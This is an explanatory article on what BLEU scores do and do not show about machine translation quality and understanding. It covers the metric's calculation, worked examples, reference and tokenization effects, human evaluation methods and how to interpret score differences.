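# What BLEU scores show, and do not show, about whether translation systems understand language

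## Translation systems, reference translations and two senses of understanding

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to translate text from one human language into another. Researchers commonly report how well such a program works with a single number, BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy"), which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed in *BLEU* (2002). A researcher compares the program's output for a test text with one or more human translations of the same text and counts the sequences of one to four words (n-grams) they share. The score ranges from 0 to 100.

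BLEU scores rose after neural networks became the dominant approach to machine translation around 2016. Some readers took this as a sign that machines had nearly caught up with human translators, or had started to understand what they were translating. These are separate conclusions, and a count of shared n-grams does not directly support either. Judging them requires some knowledge of how the systems work and how people make and grade translations, as well as deciding what "understand" means.

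### How a neural system produces a translation

A neural machine translation system is a large network of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Developers traditionally train it on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with human translations. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) list the corpora they recommended to developers that year, including European Parliament proceedings, United Nations documents, subtitles and web text.

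Training works on one pair at a time. The network receives the source sentence and the opening words of the human translation, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) The training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the word the human translator actually used becomes more probable. For a source sentence x and a translation with words y1 to yn, the quantity that training pushes up is

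P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

To translate a new sentence, the system picks a probable first word and adds it to the output. It then recomputes the probabilities with that word included and picks the next one, repeating this until it picks an end-of-sentence marker.

Developers don't program in a dictionary or a grammar, and no step of training checks meaning. Training rewards the network for matching a human translator's words, which is close to what BLEU measures. A high score might therefore show only that training worked as designed, on text much like the training text. But the translator's next word often depends on facts about the situation the sentence describes, and a network trained enough to predict that word may learn whatever it needs to get those facts right. We can't tell from the training method alone which of these has happened.

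The typical system of 2017 had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which produced the translation from them. It usually handled each sentence alone. General large language models now do much of this work. They first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of ordinary text, most of it without a paired translation. They then translate when a user asks them to. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) noted the change in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "The LLM Era is Here ...". According to the 2025 report, all but one of that year's outside entries used such models. In twenty-three entries the teams trained an existing model further, and in eight they only wrote prompts for one. These are competition entries, so they are weak evidence about which systems consumer translation apps use.

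These systems still generate text word by word, but that may no longer be the whole process. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt a language model to refine its translation repeatedly, producing a pool of candidates. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the output.

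### Test sets and references

Most of the public evidence on translation quality comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Its organisers release a test set of source texts, then score the translations that developers send back. The 2025 general task covered 60 systems, including 24 that the organisers added by collecting output from language models and online services.

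Fair test sets are hard to make. Older texts may already be in a system's training data, so Kocmi and colleagues used news articles from February 2025 and social media threads from March and April. They chose only texts originally written in the source language, because translated text has a recognisable style and distorts the results. They also kept the documents that a model predicted would be hardest to translate, because current systems did too well on easy ones. Scores from different years' test sets therefore can't be compared directly.

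A reference translation is a human translation of the test text, against which researchers compare system output. Papineni and colleagues state the premise behind this comparison, that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. They also acknowledge that a sentence typically has many perfect translations. For example, "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do" can all translate the same source sentence, but a reference usually contains only one of them. Professional agencies translated the 2025 test sets, but Kocmi and colleagues caution that such translations may contain errors and are not edited as thoroughly as sworn or published ones.

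By 2026, humans were contributing less to reference translations. In its plan for that year's task, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and warned that many language pairs would have no human reference. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes substitutes built for sixteen pairs, ten of which had no human reference. Seven models translated the documents, other models estimated the quality of each translation by comparing it only with the source text, and a selection program kept one translation per document as a "pseudo-reference".

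The team ranked systems with chrF, a relative of BLEU that counts shared sequences of characters, and compared the ranking with that of human judges. On a scale where 1 means identical order, agreement was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with a human reference, though the comparison covers only the six pairs where human references existed. GPT-5.5 scored highest of all systems against the pseudo-references, while human judges placed it eighth. It had produced 23% of the pseudo-references, so its score partly measured similarity to its own output.

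### How people grade translations

Human graders judge a translation's adequacy, which is how much of the source meaning it keeps, and its fluency, which is how well it reads in the target language. A translation can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a system that translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with the verb *eingeben*, which means to enter something on a keyboard. The German is grammatical, but it means that somebody typed the dimension in. A reader who saw only the German might find it odd without guessing the original English.

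WMT's graders gave separate scores for adequacy and fluency in 2006 and 2007. Then they ranked outputs against each other, and from 2017 they gave each translation a single score from 0 to 100. Nobody can tell what a single score was given for, and the same paper cites evidence that such scores reflect fluency more than adequacy. In the two methods now in use, annotators mark the errors.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator highlights each error in the translation, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates it major or minor. A common scoring formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor error, so a passage with two major errors scores −10 and one with no errors scores 0. The score has no lower limit, and a long passage tends to lose more points than a short one of the same quality.

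In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator highlights errors and marks them major or minor, without sorting them into categories as MQM does. The annotator also flags omissions with a special tag, then scores the whole segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100 with the highlighted errors still in view. ESA is cheaper than MQM because translators can do it without MQM training. In 2025, WMT used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two.

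*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that puts several translations of the same text side by side and attaches descriptions to the scores: 85 to 100 means complete transfer of meaning in perfectly natural language, 45 to 60 means that the main ideas come through with noticeable inaccuracies, and 20 or below means that the translation violates the meaning. The score still combines adequacy and fluency. Although ESA and BLEU both run to 100, their scores are not comparable.

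Human judgement is much steadier at the system level, where it averages over a whole test set, than at the segment level. Zouhar and colleagues found that when two professional translators scored the same Japanese translation, their marks differed by 17 to 20 points on average. In the ESA paper, Kocmi and colleagues repeated an earlier MQM exercise with new annotators, who found about one error for every two segments, where the earlier group had found more than three per segment. Yet the new MQM scores and the ESA scores each put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as the earlier exercise. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) add in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that as systems approach human quality, it becomes hard to detect subtle errors with either method. They also find that both methods give more weight to accuracy than to fluency, whereas the older complaint was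 the opposite.

Human grading is still the standard for judging automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which the organisers compiled from automatic metrics, warned that it might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own candidate translations, and that the human ranking would supersede it.

### From a score to a claim about understanding

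The argument that a high BLEU score shows understanding depends on three inferences, each of which can fail while the others hold. The first is that a high score means the output is similar to a reference translation. The second is that an output similar to a reference is a good translation. The third is that a system that produces a good translation understood the text.

A BLEU score depends on the number of reference translations as well as on how similar the translation is to them. Papineni and colleagues scored the same human translator's work at 34.68 against four references and 25.71 against two. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it comes from the translation and how much from the set-up.

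A translation's similarity to the references can understate or overstate its quality. If every reference has "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points for a good phrase. Overstating quality is the more worrying error. One system in the ESA paper, translating a gardener's remark about transplanting collards, kale and chard, rendered the chard as *Schmalz* (lard) and the collards as cabbages. The annotator gave the translation 17 out of 100. In a paragraph of a hundred words, two wrong nouns would leave most of the n-grams intact.

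Many sentences can be translated correctly without understanding the situation they describe, so a system can earn a high average quality score and still fail on sentences that require that understanding. A low score also doesn't prove that the translator misunderstood the source. In 2025, the human translations from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 9.6 out of 100 on ESA, though the translators presumably understood the English. The cause may be their Maasai or the grading, since annotators agreed with each other less on this pair than on any other with a reported figure. Some Serbian translations lost marks the same year because they used the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic.

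### Two senses of understanding

The last step also depends on what one counts as understanding, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind.

Behavioural understanding means reliably getting the meaning right when that requires inference about the situation described, whatever goes on inside the system. Consider translating "She poured water from the jug into the glass until it was full" into German. The pronoun for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. The glass, *das Glas*, is neuter and the jug, *der Krug*, is masculine, so the translator must work out which of them was full. If "full" is changed to "empty", the pronoun has to change too. English grammar doesn't settle the choice, so the translator has to know that pouring empties the jug and fills the glass. A single correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, because a system might simply favour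 the more common pronoun. Correct answers across many such pairs, with unfamiliar objects and wording, would be hard to explain that way.

In the stronger sense, a system understands "water" only if, besides using the word correctly, it connects the word to water itself or to some experience of it. Philosophers disagree about whether training on text could supply such a connection and whether understanding requires one.

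Different evidence bears on each sense. Challenge sets test behavioural understanding most directly, because each item checks one ability, such as choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word. Comparisons with human translators test it less directly, since an overall grade mixes sentences that require inference with sentences that don't. Studies of the numbers inside a network can show whether something there tracks meaning, which would give a reason to expect good behaviour on new sentences. Whether it would also be evidence of understanding in the stronger sense depends on one's philosophical view. BLEU has no bearing on the stronger sense, because a person with a lifetime's experience of water and a program with none get the same score if they write the same words.

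BLEU can overstate a system's ability, by giving a high score to a translation with a wrong noun, or understate it, by penalising a sound translation that matches no reference. Its flaws therefore do not by themselves favour the sceptic. Whether a system understands language may also depend on when it was built. The headline scores of 2016 and 2017 came from networks that learned mainly from sentence pairs and translated one sentence at a time. Systems in the 2026 WMT task could draw on much wider training and received whole documents, sometimes with a video or a screenshot. WMT also planned to give them instructions about tone, terminology and format, and to count failure to follow these as a translation error. Because the systems differ so much, evidence that a 2017 system did not understand what it translated is weak evidence about a 2026 system, and success in 2026 would not justify what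 people claimed for the 2017 scores.

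## Calculating a BLEU score

A program calculates a BLEU score by turning the counts of shared n-grams into four percentages, averaging them, and lowering the result if the output is too short. Most of these steps fix a problem that Papineni and colleagues found in a simpler version of the score.

### Matching n-grams

The calculation starts with precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur anywhere in a reference. Papineni and colleagues compare two English translations of a Chinese sentence with three human references. The good translation begins "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military". At least one reference contains 17 of its 18 words, and 10 of its 17 two-word sequences also match. The bad one, which contains "the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook", matches on 8 of 14 words but only 1 of 13 two-word sequences. A bad translation can have many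 of the right words in the wrong order, so longer sequences distinguish good translations from bad ones better than single words do.

Plain precision is easy to exploit. Suppose the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", and a system outputs "the the the the the the the". All seven words occur in a reference, so precision is 7/7. To prevent this, BLEU clips the count: a word can match only as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so the limit is two and the precision falls to 2/7. The same rule applies to longer n-grams:

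clipped count = min(count in the output, highest count in any one reference)

With several references, an n-gram matches if it appears in any of them. A translation can therefore share its opening with one reference and its verb with another, so scores rise with the number of references.

### From counts to a score

The program adds up the clipped matches over the whole test set, separately for each n-gram length, and divides by the number of n-grams in the output:

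p_n = clipped n-gram matches in all sentences / n-grams in the whole output

This differs from scoring each sentence and averaging the scores, because long sentences contain more n-grams and so count for more.

BLEU then combines p1 to p4 with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root. Precision drops steeply as n-grams get longer, so the single-word figure would dominate an ordinary average. In a geometric mean, halving any of the four lowers the score by the same 16%. Papineni and colleagues stopped at four words because scores with that limit agreed best with the ratings of English-speaking judges, though limits of three and five did about as well.

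Precision alone also rewards very short translations. If a system translated the Chinese sentence above as "of the", it would score 2/2 on single words and 1/1 on two-word sequences. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the reference's words that the output reproduces. Papineni and colleagues rejected this because they expected several references. If the references were the three versions of "I always do" quoted earlier, the output with the best recall would be "I always invariably perpetually do", which is worse than any of them. Evaluations usually have only one reference, according to *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018). The objection doesn't apply in that case, but the standard formula still leaves recall out.

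BLEU has a brevity penalty instead. Let c be the total length of the output. For each sentence, the program picks the reference closest in length to the output, and r is the sum of those lengths. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words and the output has 12, that sentence adds 12 to r. The penalty is

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

For "of the", with two words against a closest reference of 16, BP is exp(−7), or about 0.0009. Output that is too long needs no separate penalty, because the extra words already lower its precision. Papineni and colleagues compute the penalty over the whole test set so that a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another. The full formula, on the 0 to 100 scale, is

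BLEU = 100 × BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

### A worked example

Take a single reference of ten words, "the committee did not approve the new budget on friday", and two candidate translations:

- Candidate A: "the committee did approve the new budget on friday"
- Candidate B: "on friday the committee did not pass the new budget"

A reverses the meaning and B is correct.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
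|---|---|---|
| One-word precision | 9/9 | 9/10 |
| Two-word precision | 7/8 | 6/9 |
| Three-word precision | 5/7 | 3/8 |
| Four-word precision | 3/6 | 1/7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.748 | 0.423 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 10/9) = 0.895 | 1 |
| BLEU | 66.9 | 42.3 |

Every word of A is in the reference, but leaving out "not" creates the pair "did approve", which the reference lacks. As a result, one two-word sequence, two three-word sequences and three four-word sequences in A have no match. A is also one word short, which lowers its score by another 10%. B scores lower than A because it differs from the reference in two places. "Pass" matches nothing, so no longer sequence containing it matches either, and moving "on friday" to the front creates the unmatched pair "friday the". The only four-word sequence in B that matches is "the committee did not".

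A second reference can reverse the result. If another translator had written "the committee did not pass the new budget on friday", B's score would rise to 83.1 and A's would stay at 66.9. A reader who saw only the single-reference scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which candidate was better.

### What the formula leaves out

Small changes to the committee sentence show which differences affect the score. All the figures below use the original single reference.

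| Output | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| the committee did not approve the new budget on monday | wrong day | 88.0 |
| on friday the committee did not approve the new budget | correct | 83.1 |
| the committee did approve the new budget on friday | reversed | 66.9 |
| the committee did not approve the budget on friday | correct, less specific | 66.9 |
| the committee did not pass the new budget on friday | correct | 65.8 |
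| the committee did not reject the new budget on friday | reversed | 65.8 |
| on friday the committee did not pass the new budget | correct | 42.3 |
| the new budget pass on friday the committee did not | garbled | 42.3 |

The BLEU formula does not account for how much a word matters. Dropping "not" lowers the score exactly as much as dropping "new", and replacing "approve" with "reject" lowers it as much as replacing it with "pass". A word's position affects the score more than its meaning does. Because "monday" is the last word, it breaks only one n-gram of each length, while a new verb in the middle breaks up to four. The garbled sentence gets the same score as the correct one because it consists of the same matching pieces in a different order.

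Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested this on a larger scale in *DEMETR*. They took machine translations into English, checked them by hand, and inserted one error into each. The errors they classed as critical included changing "recommended" to "didn't recommend", "pain" to "pleasure" and 1979 to 1997. BLEU was lower for the damaged version in 80.3% of these cases. That is a poor result for an easy test, since the damaged version was always worse and differed in only one respect. In the remaining cases, the two versions tied or the damaged one scored higher. A tie can occur when the original word already differed from the reference, because replacing it with a wrong word removes no match.

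Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Beyond BLEU*, using pairs of sentences that share most of their words. Some pairs were true paraphrases, and in others, swapping or reordering words had changed the meaning. Across seven languages, a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scored higher than a randomly chosen changed pair 61% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

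BLEU also cannot recognise synonyms unless they appear in another reference. This matters because translators' wording varies so much. Koehn (2011) prints ten different human translations of one Chinese sentence, and remarks that the same translators would produce still more versions the next day. Ranum and colleagues measured the effect on nearly 2,000 sentences that each had several faithful German versions. Scores for different versions of the same sentence typically varied by 7.7 points, and translations of unrelated sentences scored only 16.5 points lower on average. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) reports that paraphrasing a system's output, while keeping the overall sentence structure, cut its BLEU score by slightly more than half.

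The BLEU calculation doesn't use the source text. If the original had said that the committee approved the budget, and the human translator had added "not" by mistake, candidate A would be the correct translation but would still score 66.9. A system can also gain points by guessing what texts of a given kind usually say. Ranum and colleagues tested six systems that translate videos of sign language into written text. When they masked the signer's hands, three of the six kept 80 to 83% of their BLEU score on a test set of German weather forecasts. With both hands and face masked, five of the systems still scored 7.3 points on average, about three times the gap between the best and worst of the six on unmasked video.

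Part of the explanation is that common grammatical words are easy to guess. Words such as articles and prepositions accounted for 37% of the systems' BLEU credit, and many of them have no separate sign. But the systems did use the video, because every system's score fell to 1.2 points or less when noise replaced the visual input. The masks also left the outline of the hands visible, and blocking out the whole area lowered scores further. Weather forecasts are unusually predictable, so guessing would help less in translating varied news text.

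### Single sentences and zero counts

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to judge whole test sets rather than single sentences. One practical reason is that a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. In the committee example, "On friday the committee rejected the new budget" is a good translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. In a whole test set, at least one sentence almost always has a four-word match, so the score is above zero.

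Researchers who need sentence scores replace the zeros with small positive values, which is called smoothing. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven smoothing methods. The choice of method greatly affects the score. If the zero match count is replaced with 0.1, the "rejected" sentence scores 15.7. A widely used scoring script from NIST, the US standards agency, replaces it with 0.5, which gives 23.5. A third method adds one to the matches and totals for all sequences of two or more words, which gives 31.3. A BLEU score for a single sentence therefore means little unless the smoothing method is stated.

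Smoothing doesn't make these scores reliable. Chen and Cherry compared them with people's choices between two English translations of the same sentence. BLEU matched the human choice about 58% of the time without smoothing and about 62% with the best smoothing method.

### When errors average out

Papineni and colleagues, who designed BLEU, argue that errors like the one it makes on the committee sentence cancel over a large test set, which they sum up as "quantity leads to quality". BLEU will sometimes penalise a good phrase and sometimes reward a bad one, but it treats all systems alike, so the errors should affect each of them about equally.

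In their 2001 report, Papineni and colleagues divided a test set of 500 sentences into 20 blocks of 25. Two commercial systems averaged 8.1 and 9.0 across the blocks. Each system's score varied by 2 points or more from block to block, but the second system led consistently enough that chance was an unlikely explanation (the paired t-statistic was 3.4, and 1.7 would have been significant). In an experiment they called preliminary, the three machine systems also kept the same ranking when each news story had only one reference, chosen at random from four.

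These results show that the ranking did not depend on which sentences were in the test. Whether it was the right ranking is a separate matter, and it depends on what kind of errors BLEU makes. Suppose that on each sentence BLEU favours one system over another by some undeserved amount, and that this amount varies randomly by about 20 points. Averaged over n sentences, the random variation shrinks to 20/√n, which is less than half a point for 2,000 sentences. If BLEU also favours one of the systems by 3 points on average, those 3 points remain however many sentences the test contains. (BLEU pools counts instead of averaging sentence scores, but the same reasoning holds approximately.)

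Averaging works when BLEU's errors are unrelated to which system produced the sentence. If two systems choose synonyms equally often, both lose about the same number of matches. Averaging fails when one system does something that BLEU misjudges more often than the other does.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 ten-word sentences, 50 of which contain "not" in the same position as in the committee sentence. One system reproduces every reference exactly, except that it always drops "not". It scores 98.5. A second system keeps every "not" but uses a harmless synonym in the middle of 100 sentences, and it scores 96.8. The first system scores higher even though it reverses the meaning of every negative sentence. A test set of 100,000 sentences in the same proportions would give the same two scores.

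The references can introduce a systematic error too. Papineni and colleagues relied on several translators with different styles, and advised that if a test set has only one reference per sentence, the references should not all come from the same translator. Otherwise, a system whose style resembles that translator's has an advantage throughout the test.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) estimates how much of BLEU's error averaging can remove. Wei and Jia compared 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019. In 14.1% of pairs, human judges gave the lower rating to the system with the higher BLEU score. Wei and Jia then resampled the test sentences and the human ratings many times to see which disagreements were due to chance. Variation in BLEU from the choice of sentences accounted for only 0.7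 percentage points, and noise in the human ratings for 0.8. The other 12.7 points came from pairs that BLEU would order wrongly even with an unlimited test set.

By this estimate, the test sets were already so large that averaging over more examples would have helped little. However, most of the ratings came from crowdworkers and researchers, and Wei and Jia assume that these raters had no systematic preferences of their own. If they did, some of the 12.7 points may be the raters' error. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, had already argued that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and gave two cases in which BLEU and human judgements diverged.

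The move to neural systems may have produced a systematic error of this kind. Older phrase-based systems joined stored fragments of earlier human translations, which helped them reproduce a reference's exact word sequences. Neural systems may reword more freely. In *Empirical evaluation of NMT and PBSMT quality*, Shterionov and colleagues (2017) proposed that BLEU underestimates neural systems for reasons related to its reliance on n-grams. They trained both types of system for five language pairs, with a limit of four days for each neural system. The phrase-based systems had the higher BLEU score in all five. Yet in the 2018 version of the study, which also used human evaluation, they concluded that the neural translations were substantially better. If BLEU was biased in this way, BLEU comparisons between the two technologies at the time understated how much translation had improved.

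## Reading a score near 40

BLEU scores of about 40 became familiar through two Google papers that tested systems on news articles that WMT released in 2014. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports an average of 38.95 for English to French across eight separately trained networks. Extra training that directly rewarded overlap with the reference raised the average to 39.92, and combining eight of the retrained networks raised the score to 41.16. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network design that relates words to each other directly instead of working through the sentence in order. Its larger version scored 41.8 according to the abstract and results table, though a sentence in the body gives 41.0.

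A score of about 40 was the better of two results for these neural systems. Their scores for English to German were much lower. Google's 2016 system reached 24.61 with one network and 26.30 with eight, and the Transformer reached 28.4.

### What a score of 40 measures

Suppose that 70% of the words in a system's output match the reference, along with 47% of the two-word sequences, 33% of the three-word sequences and 24% of the four-word sequences. If the output is also long enough to avoid the brevity penalty, then

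BLEU = 100 × (0.70 × 0.47 × 0.33 × 0.24)^(1/4) ≈ 40

A 25-word sentence contains 22 four-word sequences, so about five of them would match. The other 17 could be mistranslations or good alternative wording.

A human translator can score 100 only by writing the same words as a reference, so a score of 40 does not mean 40% of human quality.

### What human translators score

Papineni and colleagues scored two human translators and three commercial systems. The first translator, a native English speaker, scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four. Against two references, the second translator, a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English, scored 19.3, and the systems scored between 5.3 and 9.3. If 100 were the human level, the native English speaker's 25.7 would be only about a quarter of it. The gap between the two translators is also hard to interpret, because judges who read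 only the English preferred the native speaker's version, but judges who also knew Chinese rated the two about equally.

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) provides a closer comparison for the Google scores. Ten people translated 500 sentences from each of the same 2014 test sets. Scored against each other, their translations got 44.8 for French and 34.0 for German, which are 3.0 and 5.6 points higher than the Transformer's scores. The comparison is rough because Vaswani and colleagues used the full test sets and the original references.

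*Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* (2023) reports higher scores for human translators, 42.5 for English to German and 41.8 for Chinese to English. These are probably inflated, because the translation and the reference were both drawn at random from the same small set of human versions, so a translation was sometimes compared with itself. With four versions of each Chinese sentence, this would happen about a quarter of the time.

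Machine translations sometimes get higher BLEU scores than human ones. Koehn's *What is a Better Translation?* (2011) noted that human translations scored "barely higher (if at all)" than machine translations, even though they were better. CSA Research's *A Cynic's Guide to "Winning" at Machine Translation* describes a test in which 11 human translations were each scored against the others, and one online system outscored eight of them. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) compared Google Translate with published, professionally edited translations of literary paragraphs. Google Translate had the higher BLEU score in over 60% of cases.

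One reason may be that systems choose more predictable wording than people do. Suppose 60% of translators would render a word one way and 40% another, and both versions are correct. A system that always picks the more common version matches a randomly chosen reference 60% of the time. A translator who picks between the two versions in the same 60/40 split matches it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

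Ott and colleagues found this kind of preference in a controlled experiment. They replaced certain words in the training text with one of two substitutes, at a fixed rate. When the trained system searched for the most probable translation, as systems normally do, it used the more common substitute more often than the training text did.

A system could therefore equal a human translator's score while making errors the translator wouldn't make, because its predictable wording makes up for the points lost to those errors. A score of 40 alone doesn't show whether a system is near human level or far from it.

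### What changes the score without changing the system

Adding references can raise the score substantially. Ott and colleagues scored one system's French output at 41.6 against the original reference and 81.5 against ten others. Post found that a single extra reference raised an online system's English to Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. He also points out that some well-known Arabic and Chinese test sets came with four references, so systems scored in the high 40s and later the low 50s on them. People who saw these scores without the number of references got the impression that systems did unusually well on those languages.

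The style of the references also affects the score. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) asked linguists to paraphrase as much as possible, without changing the meaning, the references for a 2019 English to German test. Facebook's system, which human judges had ranked first, scored 43.6 against the original references and 15.1 against the paraphrases. Human raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), but that difference is far too small to explain the drop.

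A better explanation is that translators tend to keep the sentence structure of the source, so a system that does the same will reproduce many of their stock phrases. The four-unit sequence that matched most often in Facebook's output, 28 times, was the German for "he said" between a comma and a full stop. Freitag and colleagues describe such matches as crucial for scores above 40. Against the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were more informative phrases, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", but each matched only three times.

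Scores also vary by language. Ott and colleagues' human translators scored 10.8 points lower in German than in French. The Transformer scored 13.4 points lower in German, so much of its gap may come from the languages and the test texts. Training data probably contributed too, since the French set had about 36 million sentence pairs and the German set about 4.5 million.

Even within one language pair, BLEU scores can vary widely depending on which articles are translated. Google's 2016 English to French network scored about 39 on the 2014 WMT articles but about 31 on those from 2012 and 2013. The team had used the older articles to choose the network's settings, which should, if anything, have raised its score on them.

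Scores also vary with tokenization, the step that splits text into the units to be counted. For example, "rich-text" can be one unit or several. Post scored one online system's translations for 12 language directions using three common ways of splitting the text. The highest and lowest scores differed by about 1.0 point on average, and by 1.8 points for German to English. Ignoring capitalization usually raised the scores further. When he replaced rare words with a single "unknown" marker in both the output and the reference, the Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4, because any rare word could then match any other.

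Unusual text can produce bigger differences. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example using glosses, or written labels for signs, some of which end in an asterisk. The same output scores 25.61 with the scoring program's default settings, which treat each asterisk as a separate unit that can match other asterisks, and 10.18 when the labels are left whole.

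These details affect how much we can conclude from the Google results. Post could not tell from either paper whether the scores ignored capital letters. The Transformer beat the best earlier French score in its table, 41.29, by only half a point, less than the average spread Post found from tokenization. There are two versions of the 2014 English to German test set, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers didn't say which they used.

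Post released a program called SacreBLEU to remove this kind of variation. It downloads the references itself, applies a standard tokenization, and prints a line that records the test set, the number of references, how capitals were treated, and other settings. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a faster program for computing BLEU during training, still describes SacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores. Two scores on the same test with the same SacreBLEU settings were calculated the same way. But matching settings don't make a French score comparable with a German one, or correct for references in an unusual style.

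A score can also rise because the training data included the test material. Diego Bartolome, the head of a translation technology company, told Slator, a news site for the language industry, that testing a system on text related to its training content can give an artificially high score. If the system with precisions of 70, 47, 33 and 24% had also memorised the references for an extra tenth of the test set and reproduced them exactly, its score would rise from 40 to about 47. This is a particular concern for the 2014 test sets, whose references have been public for over a decade.

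### Labels for ranges of scores

Some guides label ranges of BLEU scores by quality. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* labels scores below 10 "almost useless", scores from 40 to 50 "high quality translations", and scores above 60 "quality often better than human". The page calls the ranges a rough guideline and warns that BLEU captures meaning poorly, but it doesn't specify which languages, what kind of text or how many references the ranges assume. The next table applies these labels to some of the scores above.

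| Translation | BLEU | Google Cloud's label |
|---|---|---|
| Non-native translator's English, two references | 19.3 | Hard to get the gist |
| Native speaker's English, two references | 25.7 | Gist is clear, but significant grammatical errors |
| The same translation, four references | 34.7 | Understandable to good |
| Human translators' German, scored against each other | 34.0 | Understandable to good |
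| Facebook's German, original references | 43.6 | High quality |
| The same output, paraphrased references | 15.1 | Hard to get the gist |
| Ott and colleagues' French output, one reference | 41.6 | High quality |
| The same output, ten references | 81.5 | Often better than human |

The same translation can get a different label when the references change. The top label has a further problem, because a system that improved on the reference would lose points wherever its wording differed. John Tinsley, who ran the translation company Iconic, told Slator that a score above 60 probably means a mistake in the testing.

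*Local Translation Services for Neglected Languages* (2021) applied labels of this kind to the scores of some small translation models and compared the results with volunteers' ratings of sample output. The ratings were lower than the scores suggested. The Italian system scored 79 when only single words counted, which would put it in Google Cloud's top range, but the average human rating was equivalent to 38. Scores based on sequences of three and four words were closer to the human ratings. The gap arose partly because single-word scores run much higher than full BLEU scores, so the same labels can't apply to both.

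Labels are most useful at the bottom of the scale. Tinsley thought that a score of 35 had no meaningful relationship to quality, but that a score below 15 probably meant very bad output. For ordinary text with a single conventional reference, a score that low is a reasonable cause to look for a fault. The Facebook example shows why someone should still read the translations before concluding that the system is bad.

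### How large a difference matters

Comparing two systems on the same test avoids many of these problems, since both have the same texts and references. The remaining difficulty is knowing how large a difference has to be before people would notice it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, studied this with 6,530 pairs of systems, covering 94 languages, whose translations people had already rated. They grouped pairs with similar BLEU differences and calculated how often the human ratings favoured the system with the higher score. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results:

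| Difference in BLEU | Estimated agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 50% |
| 1.06 | 65% |
| 1.39 | 70% |
| 2.34 | 80% |
| 3.35 | 85% |

The estimates never reach 90%, and in the data agreement stayed below that level even at a difference of 6 points. The smoothed curve also somewhat overstates agreement in places. Before smoothing, agreement reached 80% only at a difference of about 3.5 points.

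These averages combine two uses of BLEU that differ greatly in reliability. When one system was an improved version of the other, a 2-point gain matched the human preference about 90% of the time. When the systems were unrelated, the figure was about 55%, barely better than chance. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU to compare unrelated systems. A team checking whether a change has improved its own system can therefore rely on BLEU much more than a reader comparing two companies' scores.

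The thresholds may not hold for current systems, because almost none of the systems in the study were large language models. Kocmi and colleagues also lacked the data to check whether a gain from 20 to 21 is as meaningful as a gain from 60 to 61.

A statistical significance test checks only whether a difference in BLEU scores could easily have come from the choice of test sentences. With a large enough test set, even a difference too small for people to notice will be statistically significant.

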